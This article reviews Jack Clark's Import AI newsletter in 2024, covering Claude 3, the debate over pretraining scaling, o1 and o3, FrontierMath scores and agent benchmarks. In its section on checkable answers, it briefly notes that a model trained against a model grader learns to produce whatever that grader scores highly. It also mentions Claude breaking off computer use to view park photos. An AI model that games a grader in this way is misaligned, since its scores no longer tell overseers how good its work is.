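# Import AI in 2024: Claude 3, reasoning models and the doubts about scaling

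## The newsletter, its author and its coverage of Claude

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research, written by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Clark started it in 2016 and was still writing it in much the same form ten years later, when *Import AI 457* led with an investigation of a twenty-year-old piece of sabotage software. The 2024 issues cover a year in which large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, got much better at mathematics and programming, and Meta and several Chinese companies gave strong models away. By the autumn, people inside and outside the industry were arguing over whether ever larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Clark took a side while working at Anthropic, one of the companies with the most at stake.

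Clark came to AI from journalism. In a short note for subscribers, he says he covered distributed computer systems for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg, then became policy director of OpenAI and later joined Anthropic. He says he writes the newsletter to make a fast-moving technical field "legible" to a large number of people. He occasionally adds an insider's view, as in *Import AI 388*, where he reviews a role-playing game about rival AI developers and remarks that its dilemmas match experiences at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

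### What an issue contains

An issue is a series of items, most of them about a single research paper or product. Each item opens with a headline and a one-line comment, often a joke. In *Import AI 384*, for example, Clark introduced a new training technique as something that "could be a big deal, or could be a nothingburger". A summary with many quotations follows, then a paragraph headed "Why this matters", then links. A few items break this pattern. In *Import AI 363*, Clark gave a home-made killer drone two paragraphs and no "Why this matters". The issue ends with "Tech Tales", a very short science fiction story, and a list of what inspired it.

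Readers of the archive can check an item's summary against the original work it reports. The "Why this matters" section is Clark's opinion, and it often goes well beyond the paper. For instance, an item about a two-legged robot walking around San Francisco ends with his forecast that such robots will get very good very quickly.

Clark is much more tentative about policy than about what AI systems will be able to do. In *Import AI 377*, he says that he often admits in public to being confused or unsure about policy, and that he does so deliberately because too many people in AI policy make overconfident statements.

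Clark published Import AI approximately weekly, with 32 issues in the 42 weeks between 11 March and 23 December 2024. One issue was short because he was parenting alone that weekend.

### Some terms, and the year's releases

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set most of them during **pretraining**, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. These pieces, called tokens, are usually words or parts of words. Clark writes in issue 362 that OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 400 billion tokens, while Google's Gemma 7B, from February 2024, was a twenty-fifth of the size and learned from 6 trillion tokens.

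A **scaling law** is a measured pattern in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add computation, data or parameters. A common form is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the error, C is the computation used in training, E is the part of the error that no amount of computation removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller training runs. Every tenfold increase in C therefore shrinks the removable part of the error by the same percentage. The law does not predict how much a given fall in error will raise exam marks or increase the useful work a model can do, and much of the 2024 dispute was about that relationship.

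In **reinforcement learning**, developers score a model's outputs and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, this stage comes after pretraining. OpenAI used it in 2024 to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. A known weakness is that the questions, or very similar ones, can end up in the training data. In October Clark covered a study in which Apple researchers changed the names and numbers in the questions of a popular school-mathematics test. Every model's score dropped. The researchers questioned whether the models reason at all, but Clark noted that the biggest models' scores dropped least and called this "a very optimistic sign".

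Anyone can download the trained parameters of an **open-weight model**, but its data and code may stay secret and its licence may restrict use. Clark therefore warned readers that "open" does not mean open source when applied to Meta's Llama models.

The main releases of 2024 were these:

- **4 March:** Anthropic released Claude 3, in three sizes named Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.
- **18 April:** Meta released Llama 3, an open-weight family.
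- **13 May:** OpenAI released GPT-4o.
- **20 June:** Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An upgraded version followed on 22 October, along with a feature that let the model operate a computer.
- **23 July:** Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters.
- **12 September:** OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. The full version came out on 5 December.
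- **20 December:** OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and released it the following April.

### Claude 3 in issue 364

Clark wrote about Claude 3 in *Import AI 364* on 11 March, a week after the launch. The item is one of the shortest in the issue, with two brief paragraphs and some links, while the item on a model of DNA sequences is several times as long. Clark calls Opus, the largest of the three Claude 3 models, "at least temporarily" the most powerful model open to the public, citing its scores of 50.4% on GPQA Diamond, 86.8% on MMLU and 60.1% on MATH.

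GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not give away the answers. On the full set, experts in the right field averaged about 65% and skilled people from other fields about 34%. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Diamond is a harder subset of 198 questions. MMLU is broader and easier, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. It is in English and leans on American material. The 9 December issue of Import AI (2024) covers Global MMLU, a translated version from researchers at Cohere and eleven other institutions. MATH consists of problems from American high-school competitions, and the model has to produce the answer rather than choose from options.

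After giving the scores, Clark plays them down. He writes that the best way to understand the models is to use them. He had been able to do so "for a while", and found that Opus felt like a knowledgeable colleague whose insights sometimes made him question his own thinking. Clark (2024) made the same point in November in *Import AI 391*, where he admired the scores of Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Tencent, and added that there was no substitute for talking to the model.

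The Claude item ranks Opus first in the world but gives no figures for any other model, so readers cannot check the ranking from the item. Two issues earlier, Clark had compared Google's Gemma with Llama 2 on three benchmarks. The Hunyuan item has a paragraph of caveats, including a warning that Chinese laboratories have sometimes inflated their results. The Claude 3 scores were Anthropic's own, but Clark added no caveat beyond the general advice to try the model.

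The lead did prove temporary. Opus had lost it on MATH by April to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo dated 9 April, which scored 73.4% according to a Tencent paper that Clark (2024) cited in *Import AI 378*. GPT-4o beat Opus on all three tests in May, by OpenAI's own figures. But its margin on GPQA depends on who measured it. A Microsoft comparison in the 23 December issue of Import AI (2024) puts GPT-4o at 50.6%, which is 0.2 percentage points above Anthropic's figure for Opus.

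Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. Goldman (2024), in *Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI heats up*, reported the company's claim that the model surpassed GPT-4o. Willison (2024), an independent developer with no stake in either company, wrote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that day that it was probably the best model available and that Opus was "mostly on-par" with GPT-4o. The new model scored higher than Opus on almost all of Anthropic's internal tests, at twice the speed and a fifth of the price. So GPT-4o matched or slightly surpassed Opus ten weeks after Opus's release, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly surpassed Opus after fifteen.

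### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seen through other people's tests

Issues 378 to 382, which run from 6 July to 12 August, have no item on the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They mention the model only where an outside group had tested it, and not always to its advantage. In issue 380 Clark covers a benchmark of real security flaws in public code, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 13.1% of the known flaws and the older Opus found 14.1%.

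The newsletter came closest to assessing Claude when it covered tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR assembled about 50 tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering and machine learning, timed people doing them, and then gave them to agents, which are models equipped with tools and left to take a series of actions towards a goal. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o completed about the same share of the tasks as the human testers could in roughly 30 minutes. On tasks that both could do well, the agents cost about a thirtieth as much as the people. In one case, the Claude agent fixed bugs in a software library for less than $2, while the human took more than two hours.

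Clark (2024) concluded from this in *Import AI 382* that the two new models were "substantially better" than GPT-4 and Opus, and that models might recently have hit an inflection point in the complexity of the tasks they could do. He also wrote that AI systems now looked less like tools and more like colleagues, a word he had used in March. The evidence is better than in the Claude 3 item because it comes from outside the company and also covers a rival, although METR had worked with both firms on their safety policies. The headline still overstates the result. It describes AI systems as beating humans at simple tasks, but METR had found them about level with a person limited to half an hour.

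The October coverage is odder. A week after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet and its computer-operating feature, Clark (2024) told readers in *Import AI 389* that "computer use is the frontier", but he was discussing a Huawei paper about training agents on Android phones and did not mention Anthropic's release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears elsewhere in the issue, in an item on people who put models into Minecraft to see what they do. One of them found Opus a "harmless goofball" that forgot to play because it was busy chatting, while Sonnet focused intently on any goal it was given. Clark grants that this is far from a proper experiment. The 11 November issue has no item on the upgrade either. The last issue of the year does mention the feature, citing as an inspiration for its closing story that Claude had sometimes broken off from using a computer to look at pictures of national parks.

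### The conflict of interest

Clark was judging the products of his own company and its competitors, and a co-founder's wealth and reputation depend on how the company does. The subscriber note states the connection plainly, and individual issues disclose smaller ties. In issue 362, a line beginning "Disclosure" says that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, whose study of neural-network training Clark was recommending, had recently joined Anthropic. Later issues disclose that two other researchers had also recently joined: a co-author of a paper on AI welfare, in November, and Durk Kingma, co-author of a method for training models across distant computers, on 23 December.

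All three disclosures concern somebody else's job. The Claude 3 item has no disclosure, though Clark's interest was largest and most direct there. Regular readers would have known that the models came from his employer, but someone who followed a link to that one issue would have had only the hint that he had been using them "for a while". In a milder case, the July issue congratulates Magic, a coding start-up, on adopting a safety policy and describes it as similar in spirit to Anthropic's own, without mentioning that Clark works there.

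Even with a disclosure line on every item, readers would not have known how much to discount Clark's judgements. The line would also not have addressed which items he chose to cover, and in a newsletter that covers perhaps half a dozen things a week, selection may matter more than tone. Readers would still have been unable to check claims that rest on private knowledge. For example, Clark predicts that Chinese companies will soon get more out of their chips than the "informally known numbers" from Western laboratories, but readers cannot look those numbers up.

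Clark's coverage of OpenAI is the best evidence that he was not simply promoting Claude. In October he reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 26% on a new test of olympiad mathematics, against 60.5% for OpenAI's o1-mini. His strongest praise of the year, by far, went to OpenAI's o3. He had described Opus as the best model for the time being, but he took o3 to mean that "basically no one is pricing in just how drastic the progress will be".

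That answers the charge of favouring Anthropic over OpenAI. It is a weaker answer to a broader suspicion of bias, because Clark concluded from o3 that the whole field was about to speed up, and a belief in faster progress helps every company raising money to train models, including Anthropic. Critics have tended to criticise him on these broader grounds. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked a later Import AI item in *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be*, he introduced Clark as "cofounder of Anthropic", but he was disputing a claim that language models in general increasingly represent the world the way people do.

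## The dispute over whether pretraining was slowing down

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the newest and largest language models were improving less than their developers had hoped. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg followed with similar reports about Google's Gemini and the largest Claude 3.5 model from Anthropic, Clark's employer. Both relied on unnamed insiders and had no measurements that outsiders could check.

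Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long a leading believer in bigger models, then said much the same under his own name. He told Reuters that the gains from pretraining had levelled off and that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling". In December he said at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computing power kept growing while there was only one internet to learn from. He also had a stake in the dispute, because he had by then left OpenAI for a start-up with much less money for giant training runs.

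Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if they carried on as before. OpenAI reported training GPT-3 on 0.3 trillion tokens in 2020, though Clark gave the figure as 0.4 trillion. In *Import AI 392* Clark put the total for Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at about 23 trillion, which he thought was the largest figure any developer had disclosed. That is nearly eighty times GPT-3's total, four years later, and a second increase of that size would take almost six times the stock Epoch estimated. Alibaba was already making up part of the shortfall with synthetic data written by an earlier Qwen model.

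Marcus had been predicting trouble since 2022, when he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws, unlike laws of physics, are regularities observed over a limited range and could stop holding at any time. He also thought that more scale would not stop models from making things up, and that investors had priced the companies as if it would. In his view, the press reports confirmed all this.

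In December, three Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, published the most careful of the sceptical essays. They called it premature to declare model scaling dead. Within weeks, industry leaders had gone from near-unanimous faith in scaling to announcing its end, with very little published evidence for either position. The three advised readers to stop deferring to insiders. They also doubted that AI's economic effects would grow as fast as the models improved, because firms take a long time to build products and adopt them.

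### What a power law implies

The simplest form of the scaling law is L = aC^(−b), which is the formula from the previous section without the fixed term E and with the constants renamed a and b. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate L, the loss. The model is given "I really like" and assigns a probability to the true next word, "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, and L is the average loss over every token in a text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

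Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who published the best-known scaling laws for language models in 2020, found a value of about 0.05 for b. With that value, a tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 11%. A steady fall in loss, by the same amount each time, gets more expensive at every step:

| Fall in loss | Multiply computation by | Total increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.9 | 8 | 8 times |
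| 0.9 to 0.8 | 11 | 87 times |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 14 | about 1,250 times |
| 0.7 to 0.6 | 22 | about 27,000 times |
| 0.6 to 0.5 | 38 | about 1 million times |

If the first run cost $100 million, the run that reached 0.8 would cost nearly $9 billion at the same price per operation. Adding back the term E makes the later steps even more expensive. So the curve has no point at which improvement stops, but a company can follow it exactly and still run out of money, chips or text.

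Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in an earlier essay that summer that whether the loss falls is a separate question from what the company gains when it does. The loss is an average over every token, including many that have nothing to do with hard questions. Benchmarks also often give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a mathematics problem takes 20 steps and one slip ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. The first improvement halves the error rate but raises the score by only 11 points, while the later ones raise it enough to look like a breakthrough. A flat benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that pretraining has stopped working, and a smoothly falling loss does little to show that the next model will be worth its price.

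### Clark's evidence from robots, genomes and a video game

Clark's confidence came largely from seeing the same pattern outside language. The March issue that covered Claude 3 opened with a University of California, Berkeley study of a two-legged robot. The researchers treated the robot's sensor readings and motor commands as a sequence and trained a model to predict what came next. Their data included about 30,000 simulated ten-second walks, about 1,000 motion-capture recordings of people, and human movements that software had extracted from YouTube videos. The robot kept closer to its intended path when the model was larger, had learned from more walks, or could take in a longer stretch of the recent past.

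The same issue covered Evo, a 7-billion-parameter model that the non-profit Arc Institute trained on the DNA of bacteria and viruses. Evo also improved steadily with scale, though two of the alternative architectures the researchers tried became numerically unstable. Clark admitted he was repeating himself when he wrote that next-token prediction works "everywhere you can get tokens".

In November Clark added a Microsoft study of *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat video game. The researchers trained some models to predict what would happen next in the game and others to predict what a human player would do. Both kinds followed power laws like those for language models, and for one design the coefficients were very close too. "Maybe there are just no mysteries?" Clark wrote. He suggested that perhaps everything in AI had a scaling law, and the rest was a matter of adding data and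 computation "in the right way".

It is impressive that these results cover three quite different kinds of data, but Clark used the term "scaling law" loosely. The Microsoft team fitted power laws, while the robot and genome results, as Clark describes them, show only that performance improved with scale. He also credited AlphaChip, Google's chip-design system, with "its own scaling law" because its lead over human designers grew across three generations of chips, though much besides the model's size changed over that time.

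The bigger difficulty is that the more careful doubters questioned how useful the next fall in loss would be when it cost billions of dollars, and a model of a video game cannot settle that. They did not deny that loss falls smoothly.

### Apple's altered school problems

Clark discussed Apple's study of altered school mathematics problems in *Import AI 387*, a month before the press reports. Many critics of language models soon quoted the study. For one test, GSM-Symbolic, Apple turned questions from the widely used GSM8K set into templates in which the names and numbers could be changed. In one question, for example, Sophie and her nephew could be replaced with any name and any relative. A second test, GSM-NoOp, added a statement that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

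Scores fell on the first test, which Apple took as a hint that the original questions had leaked into training data. On the second they fell by up to 65%, and Apple questioned whether the models were reasoning at all. Clark noted that small open models such as Mistral-7b and Gemma2-2b did far worse on the altered questions, while GPT-4o and o1-mini varied much less, and o1-preview handled the irrelevant facts best. He concluded that small models overfit, meaning they learn the particular test too closely, and that the largest ones "may really exhibit some crude reasoning".

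Apple's first result turned out to be less reliable than its second. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed the published scores and found that for most models the drop on GSM-Symbolic was no larger than chance could produce. They also noticed that the templates tended to generate bigger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder whether or not a model has seen the original question. The drops on GSM-NoOp are too large to explain this way.

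Clark's reading has a different problem. The model that resisted distraction best, o1-preview, was a reasoning model whose abilities came from reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so its score cannot show that size was what helped. OpenAI had also not disclosed the size of any of the three models Clark cited. He was right that models were becoming less distractible as they improved, but the study is poor evidence that larger pretraining runs were the reason.

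Two years later, the strong version of Apple's doubt, that models can only recall familiar exercises, looks wrong. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI credits a recent model with groundbreaking results in mathematics. A system capable only of recall would not get that far, though the model might still occasionally be misled by an irrelevant sentence.

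### A concession, and a forecast about robots

By the last issue of the year, Clark was calling the press coverage "strange". In the subheading of his item on o3 in *Import AI 395*, he wrote that everyone who thought scaling was hitting a wall was wrong. But he conceded in the text below that their claim was true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models had been gaining less on challenging benchmarks than their predecessors had.

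The Information and Bloomberg had reported a slowdown in more or less that narrow sense. Clark answered that scaling continued if one also counted the computation that models such as o3 use while answering. This is a fair reply to anyone who said that AI progress was over, but it does not address Sutskever's claim, which was about pretraining. Clark names no models and gives no figures for the shrinking gains, so readers could not tell whether he was summarising the press or drawing on what he had seen at work.

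He became more cautious about robots between March and November. In March he wrote that "we can confidently say" two-legged robots would get very good very quickly. In November he reviewed π0, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence that let robots fold shirts, load washing machines and put eggs in a carton. He was impressed, but wondered how the robot would react to having its grippers "methodically coated in jam" by his toddler. He expected robust, useful household robots by the end of the decade, but thought it very unlikely that people would have them at home "at scale" before 2027.

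The two statements are compatible, since walking across San Francisco and unloading a dishwasher while a small child removes the forks are different skills. The second is a much better forecast because it includes dates. It also relies on the doubters' point that nobody can tell from smooth improvement in a laboratory measure when a machine will be good enough for a real house. Clark made that point about robots in the same issue where he wondered whether any mysteries were left.

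The forecast's first date is 1 January 2027. In October 2025, the robot maker 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. The first deliveries were due in 2026, with company staff ready to steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. These deliveries would refute Clark only if there were many of them, and he never said how many robots would count as "at scale". The other half of the forecast runs until the end of the decade.

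### What pretraining has done since

In 2024 outsiders had to argue about pretraining without seeing the leading American companies' loss figures. OpenAI released its own on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a basis for shared safety limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The data cover 13 models from GPT-3.5 onward, which OpenAI tested before any reinforcement learning on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' summary, and the model behind the mathematical results about 0.76. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

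The loss fell very unevenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Falling from GPT-4's loss to the mathematical model's would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes less than one at the new rate. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

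The chart supports the doubters for the period they were describing, at least at OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5, because it was larger. GPT-4.5 was the public name of Orion, so the model whose disappointing results set off the dispute seems to have been the one real step forward in OpenAI's pretraining during those years. That fits a scaling law that kept working while users noticed little benefit.

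Raschka reads the same chart as proof that pretraining never plateaued and was merely boring. That is hard to reconcile with the long flat stretch, but the later drop rules out a permanent limit for OpenAI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the pattern to OpenAI failing to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixing the problem and applying two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan, now its chief science officer, published on 4 December, give this some support. According to Techkoll, METR compared the two companies and found that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The decline in Anthropic's loss also seems to have sped up in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

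Some of the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a newer model could look worse than it was if OpenAI did not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. The chart also plots loss against dates, and Raschka would prefer to see it plotted against training compute. Without compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether each unit of compute was producing less improvement.

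The shortage of text has so far been less of an obstacle than Sutskever feared, perhaps partly because developers learned to choose text better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better datasets helped as much as a twelvefold increase in computation, and better designs helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their largest runs used less than a ten-millionth of the computation of a leading commercial model, so the ratio between the two gains may differ at that scale.

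The doubters' other point, that loss and usefulness don't always improve together, has held up very well. On a capability index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December, while its pretraining made almost no progress. In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in either Epoch's index or its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the loss measure leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much it misses. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, index scores rose over time about half as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%.

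Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. How far the loss can fall after that depends on its floor, the fixed term E in the scaling law. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki concedes in his post that this floor is unknown.

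## Reasoning models and agents as a new route to progress

When Clark wrote in December 2024 that scaling was continuing, he was thinking of a kind that pretraining loss does not measure. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing, and they used far more computation on each answer than earlier models did.

### How o1 and o3 work

To train a reasoning model, developers start with a pretrained model and many problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model attempts each problem many times and writes out its working. Software marks the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce the kind of working that led to correct ones. After many rounds, the model writes longer chains of reasoning, checks its own steps and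 abandons approaches that fail. This is the general method, though OpenAI has not published its exact recipe. Earlier models could also write out their working if a user asked, but they had learned to do so mostly by imitating text.

Every token a model writes while reasoning takes another pass through the network, so a model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering uses roughly a hundred times as much computation as one that writes 200. Developers can also use more computation by running the model many times on one question and taking the most common answer. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. Its reasoning model o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers.

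### A late start on o1

Clark was slow to cover this in Import AI. He had no item on o1 in issues 385 or 386, and the model first appeared in October, in items about two mathematics tests. On olympiad problems, where most models scored 30% or less, he expected models "that wrap in RL" to do substantially better, and wondered whether the best would reach 90% within a year or only 70%. On this test o1-mini beat o1-preview by eight points. Clark did not remark on this, but the "mini" model's win suggests that size was not the most important factor.

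Clark's first real comment on the method behind models like o1 came in November, when he covered a paper on wisdom. Researchers from Waterloo, Stanford and several other institutions had argued that AI systems were intelligent but unwise, meaning that they struggled with problems that resist analysis, such as those where goals conflict or nobody can list the possible outcomes. The researchers thought wisdom required metacognition, which includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge and looking at a question from other people's perspectives. While reading, Clark had "an extremely persistent thought" that models like o1 might already be doing this when they thought out loud and tried out several perspectives. He granted that "LLM + RL" did not cover everything on the researchers' list, but suspected that the paper would soon be out of date.

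The comparison is weaker than it looks because the kind of reinforcement learning described above needs answers that software can mark, and the researchers had defined wisdom in terms of problems that have no such answer. o1 may have learned habits from mathematics that carry over to a hard career decision, but its scores on mathematics tests cannot show that it did.

### The o3 item

Import AI covered OpenAI's o3 on 23 December, three days after it was announced. Clark reported that the model had scored 88% on GPQA, 25% on a very hard mathematics test called FrontierMath and 2727 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, a score that would place it 175th among human competitors. It had also beaten paid online workers on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

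Clark argued that reinforcement learning and test-time compute had produced these gains on top of existing base models. He predicted that developers would next scale up both the base models and the reinforcement learning, that the two improvements would "stack", and that AI would therefore progress faster in 2025 than in 2024. He quoted the OpenAI researcher Jason Wei, who pointed out that getting from o1 to o3 took three months, while pretraining produced a new model every year or two.

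Wei counted three months between announcements, but users waited seven months between o1-preview and o3. At the o3 announcement, Willison noted a chart of GPQA scores that put o1-preview at 78.3%, the finished o1 at 78.0% and o3 at 87.7%. GPT-4o had scored about 50%, so the larger jump came with o1-preview in September, when the newsletter had no item on it. The finished o1 added nothing on this test. The case for faster progress rested on two jumps in one autumn. Clark's guess that better base models and more reinforcement learning would add to each other was reasonable, but he offered no measurement to show it.

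### The price of each extra point

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, tested o3 at two settings. With six attempts at each puzzle, it scored 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the computation, it scored 87.5%. That increase in computation is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 percentage points. At that rate, the remaining 12.5 points would take nearly eight more doublings, or another 230-fold increase.

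Clark gave the ratio as 170 and called the expense "perhaps the only important caveat". He worried mainly that costs had become hard to predict, because nobody knows in advance how long a model will need to reason about a question. But he left out the two scores, so his readers could not see how little the extra computation had improved the result.

Repeated attempts are also useful only if something can pick out the correct one, as automatic tests can for a computer program. Taking the most common answer fails if the model usually makes the same mistake. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, 64 attempts raise that chance to 96%, but if p is zero, no number of attempts will help. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports diminishing returns for GPT-5,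 OpenAI's model of August 2025. The first doubling of attempts added 5.4 points to the share of problems it solved at least once, and later doublings added as little as 1.5.

The best reply to the complaint about cost is that these curves describe one model, and the next model starts from a higher point. Buyers can also limit how many tokens a model uses. Epoch forces a model to answer a FrontierMath question once it has used 660,000 tokens, and stops it at a million. The dependence on checkable answers is harder to get around. A developer can have another model grade an essay or a business plan, but then the model in training learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly. All four of the tests Clark cited for o3 have answers that software can mark, as does much valuable work, including most programming.

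### FrontierMath, and what happened to the 25%

Epoch AI built the math test FrontierMath in 2024 with about 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. The answer is usually a number or a formula, so software can mark it. When Clark covered the test in November 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 2%, even though they could write and run their own code. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the problems, expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. Clark predicted that a system working on its own would score 80% by 2028.

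o3's 25% six weeks later made that look plausible, but the score soon ran into trouble. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI had funded the test. In Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organisation conceded that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing as an independent check. Many of the mathematicians had not known any of this. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it, and had received that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

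When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April, it scored about 10%. OpenAI explained that it had tuned the released model for speed, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the gap could also come from OpenAI using better supporting software or more test-time compute, or from the different problem sets, since OpenAI ran 180 problems and Epoch ran 290. The ARC Prize Foundation also found that the released model did much worse than the December preview, and it scored under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

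So Clark's figures described a model that the public never got. That does not mean OpenAI cheated, and some later evidence counts against the suspicion that it trained on the answers. In 2025 Epoch added 50 research-level problems, called Tier 4, and withheld the solutions to 20 of them from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of those 20, but only 5 of the 28 whose solutions OpenAI had. The numbers are small and the model is not o3, but a model trained on the answers should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

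On the original, easier part of the test, Tiers 1 to 3, scores have gone like this:

| Date | Model | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 2% | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | o3, before release | about 25% | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% (corrected problems) | Epoch AI |

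A model from Clark's company fulfilled his forecast at least a year early. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 88% on Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4 for the new model of the same name.

However, the test itself later changed. In 2025 Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and thought as many as 10% might have them. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch fixed most of these problems and dropped 12. If a fatal error usually meant that the official answer was wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored only about two thirds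 on the version Clark was writing about, and Clark's 80% would have been out of reach until Epoch corrected the test.

### Agents in the newsletter

Clark covered agents throughout 2024, and the early results were poor. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 369*, described OSWorld, a set of 369 everyday computer tasks, such as removing the subtitles from a video and saving them as a separate file. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, completed 12.24%. Models beat people at a few tasks that need only typed commands, such as forcing a program to close. Clark still expected AI systems to replace menus and icons as the main way people use computers. He repeated this prediction in October, with a timeframe of "a few years", when he covered Huawei's phone agents, which practised on many Android devices while training ran on a central cluster.

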